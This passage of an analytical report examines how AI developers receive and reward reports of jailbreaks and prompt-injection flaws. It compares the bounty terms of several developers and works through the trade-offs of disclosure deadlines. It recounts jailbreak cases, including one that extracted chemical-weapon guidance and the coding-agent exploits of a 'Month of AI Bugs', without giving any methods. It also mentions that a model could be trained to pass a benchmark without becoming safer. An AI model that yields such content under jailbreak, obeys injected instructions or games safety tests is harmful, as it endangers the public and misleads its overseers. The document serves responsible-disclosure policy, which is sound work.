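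The public programme had rewarded only six submissions by mid-2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but that outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't publish which submissions it accepted or rejected, or why. It also criticises the 50 percent rule, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still do a lot of damage. However, OpenAI does need some such rule, because staff must be able to confirm a report and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

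Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Its engineers acknowledged that the scope of the earlier rules "wasn't always clear", as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports. The new rules exclude jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But Google pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak a user's sensitive data without approval, and prompt injection can do both. In practice, Google judges a prompt injection by what it does to someone other than the attacker, and jailbreaks seldom qualify by that standard.

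Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this in 2026. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and could not track the report. A separate form for unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither route let them describe the jailbreak method, which a developer would need to stop further harmful answers as well as the one reported.

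In July 2025, Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, according to a survey of developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among the developers that still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026.

Anthropic accepts the most kinds of jailbreak reports. In 2024, it offered rewards for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as CBRN weapons, and in May 2025 it opened a public form for reporting them, promising to contact successful submitters within seven days. Its current bounty covers biological weapons and is open only to people it accepts, who must sign an NDA. After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added an unpaid channel for jailbreaks that make the model help with cyberattacks.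 Anyone can use it without an NDA and may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

A researcher with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons therefore has fewer places to report it than one with a Fable 5 jailbreak for cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The timing supports their explanation, but one new channel is weak evidence.

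Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak directly. In their experience, getting a finding to the right team has required personal contacts there, just as people needed personal contacts to hear about Unix flaws in 1984. Even Gleave's FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release, gets no guarantee that developers will act on its reports. They listen, but they dispute how serious the findings are.

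### Barton-Cooper's report to xAI

xAI told finders where to send jailbreaks in a contact file that was valid until June 2026. Ordinary security flaws went to a bounty programme that paid between $250 and $20,000, and the file explained at length how to write a good report. For "prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc", it gave a single sentence with the address of the AI safety team. The company's safety page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, promises, "We take every report seriously."

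In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address. By Barton-Cooper's account, the email contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply, and described the episode publicly in August 2026 without revealing the method.

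This is one party's account, in an article arguing for better reporting channels, and it doesn't establish what happened inside xAI. Staff may have read the email and strengthened the safeguards without telling Barton-Cooper. But if the account is accurate, xAI did not meet even the modest standard that Rain Forest Puppy set for vendors in 2000, which did not count automatic replies as an answer. Barton-Cooper used the address xAI had published for reporting jailbreaks, so a wrong address does not explain the silence.

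Piao and colleagues describe a similar, earlier case. Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language models. They got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, published roughly one report a day on flaws in AI agents, mainly tools that write and run computer code. He explains in *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) that vendors had already received reports of many of the flaws and fixed them, but that the project also aimed to expose vendors that did not respond.

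He borrowed the format from software security. In 2006 H. D. Moore ran the Month of Browser Bugs, and other researchers followed with months devoted to Apple's products, operating system kernels and the programming language PHP. According to *Month of bugs*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a finder may publish a flaw every day for a month because a company failed to fix one after a private report. Daily publication makes it harder for a vendor to hope that an embarrassing report will be forgotten.

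Halfway through his series of posts, Rehberger had covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and six other products. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series "fantastic and horrifying" because people had been discussing prompt injection for almost three years. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, including one on AgentHopper, a demonstration of how a virus could spread from one coding agent to another.

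The wrap-up does not count how many vendors fixed their flaws or how many never answered. Four of the 29 titles mention a fix or a CVE number, but heise online's *39C3*, a report on Rehberger's December 2025 talk, says that vendors had fixed many of the flaws. Anthropic repaired a leak in Claude Code in less than two weeks, Microsoft fixed Copilot in its August updates, and Amazon patched its coding assistant too. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025) describes responses ranging from quick patches to "months of silence", with some vendors patching quietly. The conference paper that followed, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), counts over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities and says that some vendors delayed a fix or provided none.

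*Takedown* (2025) reported 15 security issues to the makers of coding agents. Two led to fixes with CVE numbers, and two were duplicates. Vendors declined to fix some of the others because they considered the behaviour intended. Their security rules did not cover attacks that begin with something the user does, such as asking the agent to search the web or copy a project from the internet. *Takedown* argues that these rules are wrong because these are ordinary things to do with a coding agent and the consequences can be severe.

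Vendors thus neglected even some reports about prompt injection, which endangers their own users and gave them something concrete to fix. Rehberger told his audience that the patches would hold up against slightly reworded attacks, even though the underlying weakness in the models remained. He recommended enforcing security in the software that handles a model's output, because the model itself cannot be trusted. For instance, a vendor can require a user's permission before an agent runs a command. When a chatbot answers a dangerous question, the vendor may have no equivalent way to intervene except by checking the answer.

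### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies gave for excluding AI problems of all kinds. Eight said no impact had been demonstrated, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such problems could not be reproduced reliably. Four accepted the risk because they considered it low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

Developers often point out that a jailbreak doesn't attack another user. Google told finders that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and Microsoft likewise excluded attacks that generate content shown only to the attacker. A comparison from Piao and colleagues helps this argument. Nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter, so it is not obvious why producing bad text should count as a security failure in other software.

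The comparison with a spell-checker works for rude jokes and for information anyone can find with a search engine, which OpenAI also excludes. It is much weaker for weapons, because an answer that appears only on the attacker's screen can still be used to harm other people. Developers also chose to build safeguards against such answers and often advertise them, while the maker of a spell-checker has made no such promise.

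A better argument for excluding jailbreaks from security reward programmes is that developers cannot simply repair the problem a report describes. Google says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that complete protection may be infeasible. OpenAI has described them as problems that engineers cannot fix directly one at a time. If a developer blocks one prompt, the finder can change a few words and submit it again, as Pliny said he could with his own. Paying for every variation would encourage people to produce more of them, and a security reward programme is supposed to pay promptly for a problem that somebody can then fix. On this view, Google can "care deeply" about jailbreaks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* quotes it, and still exclude them from its programme.

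Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that each fix takes long-term work, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If so, a developer should want those examples. Google's past practice also weakens its argument. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections against large-scale misuse. Yet Google paid for reports of abuse risks, so the lack of a single clean fix was evidently not enough to rule out a reward.

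Developers also have to worry about volume. Far more people can write a prompt than can find a flaw in a browser, and many jailbreak for entertainment or because a chatbot has annoyed them. If all of them could demand an answer from the security team, a report of stolen customer data might wait behind hundreds of complaints about offensive text. Security staff already receive more reports than they used to. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a free file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. About three quarters of the new reports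 contained something worth examining, so the maintainer could not safely ignore them.

A developer could keep most complaints away from its security staff by giving jailbreaks a separate channel and accepting only universal jailbreaks that work on gravely dangerous topics. Anthropic's 2025 form did roughly this by asking submitters to get the model to answer one specific question about biological weapons. The developer would not have to pay for reports, so Google's objection to rewards does not rule out such a channel.

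Even that filter might let through many reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly known techniques. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore receive many serious and valid reports, which would be a burden but would also indicate that the safeguards needed work.

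### Fear of liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some silence is deliberate. They quote a 2024 warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting risks because a written record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer that has acknowledged a report of a dangerous jailbreak will find it hard to tell a court it didn't know about the problem, so it might prefer not to invite such reports.

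OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, has been cited as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism, and Anthropic had lobbied against it from the start.

Developers clearly care about liability, but that does not show that any of them ignored a jailbreak report because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic face the same risk of lawsuits and still solicit jailbreaks, although NDAs keep those reports out of public view. Silence would also give a company little protection once a report had arrived. xAI's system replied automatically to Barton-Cooper's email, so the company could hardly deny receiving it, and a plaintiff might argue that doing nothing about a known danger was worse than trying and failing to fix it. Fear of liability therefore better explains why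 a company would have no reporting channel than why it would leave an email unanswered. It is at least as plausible that an email went unanswered because a small team had too much to read.

### Neglect or disagreement

In software security, companies have a basic duty to provide a way to receive reports, and an international standard has covered the subject since 2014. More than a third of the companies in Piao and colleagues' sample had no way to receive them, as was still true of some software vendors in 2002. Most of these companies do not make the models that people jailbreak, so the lack mainly affects reports of ordinary vulnerabilities and prompt injection.

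The large developers exclude jailbreaks mostly because of a disagreement about what counts as a flaw. They announce the exclusion in advance, explain it, and pay for reports of other kinds of AI flaw. Microsoft and its critics had a similar disagreement in 1997 over the password tool pwdump, and that disagreement still left users with a problem to deal with.

The developers have good reasons not to investigate every prompt that makes a chatbot swear, but these are poor reasons for offering only a thumbs-down button or an automated email to someone with a working universal jailbreak for chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic implicitly accept this, because they pay selected researchers to find universal jailbreaks for biological weapons. It is hard to see why someone outside the programme with the same finding should have no proper way to report it. For jailbreaks this dangerous, neglect seems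 the better description of how developers respond, although the evidence that they ignore such reports still consists of a few researchers' accounts.

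## Why a deadline works for software bugs and can fail for jailbreaks

A software researcher whose report goes unanswered can set a deadline and publish the flaw when it passes. Barton-Cooper could have tried this after xAI sent only an automated reply to the report of a universal jailbreak, but publishing the method might have let anyone with an account get instructions for a chemical weapon. The case for a deadline depends on how much more damage a flaw does once it is public and how likely the threat of publication is to produce a fix, and jailbreaks often differ from software flaws in both respects.

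### The arithmetic of a deadline

Before Arora and Telang measured how disclosure affects patching, they analysed the trade-off mathematically with Hao Xu in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A much simpler version of the reasoning needs only two quantities. Let *s* be the harm a flaw causes each day while it is secret, and *p* the harm it causes each day while it is public and unfixed. Normally *p* is larger, because more attackers know about the flaw. The total harm is then:

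*s* × (days secret and unfixed) + *p* × (days public and unfixed)

Pressure on the vendor matters because it reduces the number of days the flaw stays unfixed. The table uses invented numbers: *s* is 1, *p* is 20, and people keep using the product for 1,000 days after the finder discovers the flaw.

| What the finder does | What the vendor or developer does | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports privately with no deadline | Never fixes the flaw | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 |
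| Publishes at once | Fixes it in 20 days | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| Sets a 90-day deadline | Fixes it on day 80 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| Sets a 90-day deadline and publishes | Leaves one affected model unfixed | 90 + 910 × 20 = 18,290 |

In this case, instant publication does less than half the harm of silence, because 20 bad days do less total harm than 1,000 mildly bad ones. The deadline works best when the threat of publication is enough to make the vendor hurry, because attackers then learn nothing while the vendor works on a fix.

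If the threat of publication doesn't produce a fix, the finder has to publish anyway or lose credibility, and publishing does about 18 times as much harm as silence. A fix up to 45 days late still leaves people better off than permanent silence would. But if more than about one vendor in 20 never produced a fix, deadlines would on average do more harm than silence. Software vendors seem to do better than that, since only about 3 percent of Project Zero's reports since February 2015 became public without a patch.

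Fix times for ordinary software also suit a deadline of a few months. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's effect on vulnerability research, found that Google fixed bugs that outsiders reported in its Chrome browser in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days, had a median fix time of 148 days in its most recent quarter, though that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

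Chinese law avoids the worst outcome in the table by removing the threat of publication. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes regulations, in force since September 2021, that forbid researchers from publishing a flaw's details before a fix is available. A vendor that never fixes the flaw therefore never faces publication. The vendor must report the flaw to a ministry within two days, so any pressure to fix it has to come from the state.

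### What attackers already know

If every attacker who would use a flaw already knows it, *p* equals *s*. Publishing on day 90 without a fix then gives a total of 90 + 910 = 1,000, the same as silence, so publishing is better if it speeds up the fix at all. Supporters of full disclosure often argued that this was the usual situation. Rauch wrote in 1999 that it was better to know about a problem with no patch than to be left exposed, however closely people guarded the secret.

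Bilge and Dumitras (2013) tested part of this argument in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*. They searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited a flaw before it became public, and found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and nobody had previously known that 11 of the flaws were exploited before they became public. Rauch was therefore right that attackers can have a long head start.

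But 15 of the 18 flaws had each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. *p* can therefore be much larger than *s* even when some attackers already know the flaw, because most attackers do not. The increase probably overstates the extra harm, since Bilge and Dumitras counted distinct malicious files rather than victims, and attackers often repackage the same exploit.

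A flaw can also stop being secret because somebody else finds it. Heartbleed went unnoticed in OpenSSL for about three years, until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that separate parties had independently discovered 12.7 percent of them. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, well inside a 90-day embargo.

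*Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) describes a much lower estimate by the research organisation RAND, based on 207 exploits from a private group whose members were active in the exploit trade. RAND estimated a 5.7 percent chance that somebody else would discover the flaw behind an exploit within a year, and a less than 1 percent chance within 90 days. The group probably chose flaws that were hard to find, which would partly explain the lower figures. Neither study could measure how often an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret.

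AI seems to have made rediscovery more common. In the mailing-list discussion that Stanley started in April 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains parts of the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in the same discussion that Samba had received more than one report for maybe a third of its valid security bugs.

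The overlap is far from complete, though. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), AI models searching the core of Windows found 70 distinct flaws that still crashed the test version, but only 16 were found by more than one model. Two attackers using the same model would probably find more of the same flaws.

More rediscovery increases *s*, which favours shorter embargoes. But Bagnall pointed out that AI also makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so *p* may be rising too.

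An attacker who wants to jailbreak a model does not need to find the same jailbreak as the researcher. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that some leading models have many universal jailbreaks. Publishing one more for these models adds little to an attacker's options, so *p* is close to *s*. But publication also achieves little, because the developer can block that jailbreak and leave the others.

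A jailbreak for a well-protected model is much more valuable to attackers than one for a poorly protected model. For example, publishing a successful method from Anthropic's 2025 challenge would have saved an attacker a great deal of work. Finders therefore have the strongest reason for secrecy when a developer has protected its model well. This is a little unfair to the public, who might want to know that even the best safeguards can fail.

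### What counts as a fix

When a programmer fixes a software flaw, the finder can run the exploit again to see whether it fails. Cattell and colleagues point out that AI models often have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, because their behaviour is probabilistic. The maker of a spam filter gets little use from a report of one missed email, but can use a report of an easy way to get past the filter. Fixing that weakness may take more than adding a few examples to the training data.

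A developer can make a jailbreak less reliable without eliminating it. Suppose a developer reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 80 percent to 5 percent. That is a big improvement, but if each attempt is independent, somebody who can try 20 times still has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The finder and the developer could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had met the deadline.

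CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *Securing AI* that patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of a vulnerability and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. In the invented example, suppose a fix on day 80 stops 90 percent of attempts. If the jailbreak stays secret, the remaining harm is 0.1 a day and the total is 80 + 920 × 0.1 = 172. If the finder publishes after the fix, the remaining harm is 2 a day, twice the rate before anybody reported the jailbreak. The total is then 80 + 920 × 2 = 1,920, nearly double the harm if the finder had never told anyone.

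With these numbers, daily harm after publication is lower than it was at the start only if the fix stops more than 95 percent of attempts. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the details are fairly safe to publish once a fix is in place, but for jailbreaks that depends on how good the fix is.

CSET also recommended that disclosures do more to inform users and include exploits so they can test their own systems. This is good advice for a company that has adapted an image classifier and needs to know whether its version is vulnerable. It is less helpful for jailbreaks, because the possible victims of a chemical weapon cannot protect themselves by learning which prompt produced the instructions. Users can switch off a software product once its flaw is published, but publishing a jailbreak mostly helps by putting pressure on the developer.

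### One jailbreak, many developers

A transferable jailbreak is safe to publish only after several developers have finished their fixes. Suppose it works on ten models, and nine developers fix it by day 80 while the tenth never does. The nine models account for 720 units of harm. The tenth adds another 1,000 if the researcher stays silent, but 18,290 if the researcher publishes on day 90. The deadline would do far more harm than good even if it prompted nine of the ten developers to fix the jailbreak.

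Software researchers have faced this problem too. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), a blog post, describes how the OpenBSD project broke the embargo on KRACK, a set of flaws in Wi-Fi security, by publishing its own fixes without waiting for other vendors. In another case, Intel decided not to fix a processor flaw called Data Bounce, and the researchers published their paper on the agreed date anyway.

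The example may understate the problem for jailbreaks. Someone breaking into a particular company has to find a flaw in the software that company uses, but someone who wants dangerous instructions can use any capable model that still answers. Attackers may therefore move to the tenth model. The nine fixes would still help if the tenth model were much less capable, because attackers would then get worse instructions.

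### Hosted models and released weights

AI developers have one big advantage over software vendors, because a single update protects every user at once when a model runs on the developer's own servers.

Software fixes can take months to reach users. *Aftershock* (2026) measured the delay between a fix in the main Linux code and its arrival on Google's Pixel phones. The median delay across eight cases was 181 days, and seven were still unpatched after 90 days. Users of a hosted model have no patch to install, so disclosure deadlines don't need the additional 30 days that Project Zero allows for installation and can reasonably be shorter. Transluce's 60-day limit for universal jailbreaks seems sensible in this respect.

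A software patch can also reveal the flaw it repairs. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes how Hyunwoo Kim shared a Linux fix openly while telling only a closed list of security engineers why it mattered. An outsider noticed the change, worked out its significance and published that, which ended the embargo. Users of a hosted model cannot normally see what the developer changed, so attackers learn less from a fix, but outsiders also cannot easily check it. Cattell and colleagues note that after a developer repairs a hosted model, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem, so a finder who wants credit needs to keep good records.

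None of this helps once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A deadline pressures the developer to fix those copies before the jailbreak is published, which it cannot do. Lent and colleagues accept that disclosure in this case can only be a "best-effort" attempt to alert the model's provider or the platform that hosts it.

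But people who hold the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so a skilled attacker may gain little from a published jailbreak, which brings *p* closer to *s* again. Publication matters more for unskilled attackers, who can paste a prompt but would struggle to retrain a model.

### Answers that outlast the fix

A software patch prevents further break-ins, although it cannot recover data that attackers have already stolen. After a developer blocks a jailbreak, people who used it still have the model's answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that attackers could use a public jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer fixes the model. Attackers can save weapons instructions in a few minutes and use or share them years later.

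In the example, counting this later harm might raise *p* from 20 to 70. Instant publication with a fix in 20 days would then cause harm of 1,400 instead of 400, which is worse than saying nothing for 1,000 days. A fast fix might justify publishing a software flaw before it is fixed, but it is not enough to justify doing so for this kind of jailbreak. For jailbreaks that produce rude jokes or information anyone can find with a search engine, *p* may be close to zero, and it hardly matters whether the finder waits.

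Jailbreak reports are also awkward to prove, because readers can't judge how dangerous the model's instructions were unless the finder publishes them in full.

### How fast and how completely developers fix jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies "can usually implement a fix" once they learn about a jailbreak, but do not say how long a fix takes or how often it works. They want an independent organisation to publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix, which suggests that the public has no such figures now. There seems to be no record for jailbreaks comparable to Project Zero's more than 2,000 dated reports.

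Individual cases suggest that a particular prompt is fairly easy to block but hard to keep blocked. Pliny said he could revive blocked prompts, and another researcher complained that a jailbreak Anthropic had marked "resolved" still worked. Both have an interest in showing that safeguards fail, but developers have published little that would let anyone check their claims.

Known jailbreak methods still work on some models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with released weights on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with jailbreaks based on research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent overall, and by an average of about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models.

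Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, failed to understand the altered requests, or refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak. The AI systems that graded the answers also tended to mark safe ones as unsafe. The benchmark shows that public knowledge of a method does not guarantee a defence, but it does not measure how quickly a developer could build one, because it does not follow any one jailbreak from report to repair. Its results may not apply to hosted models, which often have additional classifiers.

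Google disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about whether fixes need long-term work, but their positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a developer can train a classifier to recognise one family of attacks without making the underlying model resistant to every other family. Cattell and colleagues probably mean the larger task when they list retraining a model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose as possible remedies.

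A finder could reasonably give a developer 60 days to block the reported method and its close variants, then test the fix by retrying them many times. Demanding that the developer prevent all jailbreaks in that time would make no sense, since nobody has shown how to do so.

### Publishing part of a finding

A finder can try to keep the pressure of publication while giving attackers less help, for example by naming the model, the type of danger, the date of the report and the developer's response but withholding the prompts. Suppose this raises the daily harm to 3 instead of 20. If the finder publishes the partial account on day 90, the developer has another 303 days to fix the jailbreak before the total harm exceeds that of permanent silence, compared with 45 days under full publication. If the fix never comes, the total is 2,820, which is worse than silence but far better than the 18,290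 under full publication.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division. Confidentiality agreements would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Barton-Cooper's public account of the xAI report roughly followed this approach.

In a more elaborate example, Maple and colleagues consulted companies and other interested parties, then published the results for each hazard and the broad types of attack that worked best. They withheld the prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings, but authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence. Secrecy also protects the benchmark, because a developer that knew the exact attacks could train a model to pass the test without making it much safer.

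Under *ADVERSA*'s simpler arrangement, researchers who want the withheld prompts to replicate the work can ask the author directly. The author also left out descriptions of two of the test objectives, but offers summaries to verified AI safety researchers. This takes little effort and is better than nothing, but it leaves one person to decide who is trustworthy.

Withholding material is not always a sign of caution. Happe and Cito found that half the papers in their survey of AI hacking agents did not release their code, but only 7 percent gave security as a reason. Papers that released code were more likely to acknowledge that attackers could misuse the work, and they proposed more countermeasures. Some researchers who withheld code may have done so out of convenience or to stay ahead of competitors.

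As Rain Forest Puppy warned in 2000, a partial account of a flaw does not stop others from finding it. AI probably makes this worse, because an attacker can ask a model to try many variations on a hint. A partial account also puts less pressure on the developer, which can deny that the jailbreak was serious if no independent party has seen it. Giving auditors access helps with that, and agreed severity scores might too.

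Even so, it seems the best available option for a dangerous jailbreak that a developer has ignored. If the model's weights have been released, the finder may have to withhold the prompts indefinitely, since old copies stay vulnerable for as long as people keep them. Lent and colleagues advise researchers who decide against releasing their code to ask whether they should publish the finding at all.

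## Bounties, contracts and confidentiality agreements

A finder can publish part of a finding only if no contract forbids it. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that could help someone build a biological weapon, and require participants to sign an NDA first. Software vendors argued at length about whether to pay finders at all, and then about whether finders who accepted payment should have to keep their findings secret.

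### How software vendors began to pay

In October 1995 Netscape offered cash for reports of security flaws in a test version of its web browser. Few vendors copied the idea, and five years later Rain Forest Puppy was still discouraging people who found flaws from asking for payment because it could look like extortion.

The security company iDefense began acting as a middleman in 2002, buying flaws from independent finders, and TippingPoint followed in 2005 with the Zero Day Initiative. Both companies told the vendor about each flaw and used their early knowledge to protect their own customers. Finders did not have to negotiate with the vendor, but the buyer now decided when to publish. Other brokers sold to governments that wanted to use the flaws and needed them kept secret for as long as possible.

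At a conference in Vancouver in March 2009, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced that they would give vendors "No More Free Bugs". Vendors paid their own staff and consultants to find flaws, yet they expected outsiders to do the same work for nothing and sometimes threatened them with lawyers. The three researchers' proposal to stop reporting flaws to vendors was a new form of pressure, since supporters of full disclosure had threatened to make flaws public.

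Mozilla started paying $500 for flaws in its Firefox browser in 2004. In 2010, Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla raised its top reward to $3,000. Microsoft waited until June 2013, when Katie Moussouris launched its first bounties. One paid up to $11,000 for flaws in a preview of Internet Explorer 11, but only for 30 days. Brokers had little interest in unfinished software, so Microsoft did not have to outbid them. Another bounty paid up to $100,000 for a new technique that could defeat the general protections built into Windows.

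Microsoft's $100,000 bounty is the closest software precedent for paying for a universal jailbreak, because it rewarded a method of bypassing a whole layer of defence rather than a single bug. When the British researcher James Forshaw won it in October 2013, Microsoft kept his technique secret until it could build a defence.

By then two new companies, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, were running bounties on behalf of vendors. Such platforms recruit finders, sort the reports and handle payment. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, describes the four usual kinds of programme:

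- **Public:** the platform advertises the full rules, and any registered finder can take part.
- **Registered:** any registered finder can take part, but the platform does not advertise the programme publicly.
- **Application:** outsiders can read a short description and must apply to see the rest.
- **Invitation-only:** outsiders cannot see the programme, and the vendor picks the finders.

The platforms left vendors in control of publication. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a finder who wants to disclose a report from a public or private programme must follow that programme's policy as well as the platform's rules.

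Some vendors used that control to require NDAs, which many security researchers resented. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who found that the spread of these agreements was eroding coordinated disclosure. They also quote Moussouris, who wondered why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when payment was uncertain.

When a vendor buys a finder's silence through a bounty programme, the product's users are not a party to the sale. The vendor can then leave a flaw unfixed without its customers finding out, as vendors could in the 1980s. Finders join these programmes voluntarily, so one could argue that they have no more reason to complain than any other seller. But if the vendor rejects the report, the finder may have given up the right to speak and received nothing for it.

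### The first bounties for jailbreaks

TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, excluded model safety issues such as jailbreaks and directed them to a separate form. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers until Anthropic began testing one in August 2024.

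Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty programme that the company ran with HackerOne. Anthropic chose the participants from applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. To win, a participant had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to all ten questions on a list of forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody managed it in two months, after an estimated 3,000 hours of work.

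Four teams won the public challenge that Pliny walked away from in February 2025. According to HackerOne, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single jailbreak. Participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. One winning team used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks each.

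The two tests do not show that open contests work better than selected groups, because Anthropic changed the classifiers between them and the questions were different. But the results fit a view that Parsons quotes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that "more open programs encourage diversity of submissions" while invite-only ones make risks easier to manage. The centre suggested a hybrid in which anyone can take part and trusted testers get extra access. Parsons, whose company Intigriti runs bounty programmes, adds that many finders use public programmes to learn the skills that private ones later select for.

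Both developers nevertheless limited their later bounties to selected groups. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack unreleased classifiers for up to $25,000. That July, OpenAI (2025) announced a biology bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can act on a user's behalf. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that succeeded with several prompts. A month later, OpenAI (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5.

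OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five in April 2026 and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this temporary bounty a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

### OpenAI's higher rewards of November 2026

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical findings. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. With bonuses, the total can reach $172,000.

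These increases apply to the security bounty, which pays for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, and none of the announced changes cover jailbreaks. OpenAI had already excluded jailbreaks from its public safety bounty in March and left them to private campaigns. The most OpenAI has advertised for a jailbreak therefore seems to be the $50,000 in the biology programme, less than a third of the new maximum for a software flaw.

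The difference probably arises partly because a jailbreak report is harder to turn into a fix than a report of a software flaw. OpenAI now pays extra for a reliable demonstration of a software flaw because it helps engineers isolate and fix the fault. However, an unfixed biological jailbreak could do far more damage than most software flaws.

OpenAI also introduced a loyalty scheme with five tiers and larger bonuses at the higher ones. This is a sensible way to keep good finders, but those who expect to earn more later have a reason not to embarrass the company, even without an NDA.

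### The terms compared

The table compares the two biology-related bounties with the unpaid programme that Anthropic opened on HackerOne for jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Most of the grading and publication terms come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and the rest come from the developers' announcements.

| Clause | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme |
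|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | OpenAI selects from applicants | Anthropic selects from applicants | Open to anyone |
| Reward | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, with smaller awards possible | Up to $25,000 in May 2025 | None |
| NDA | Required | Required | Not required |
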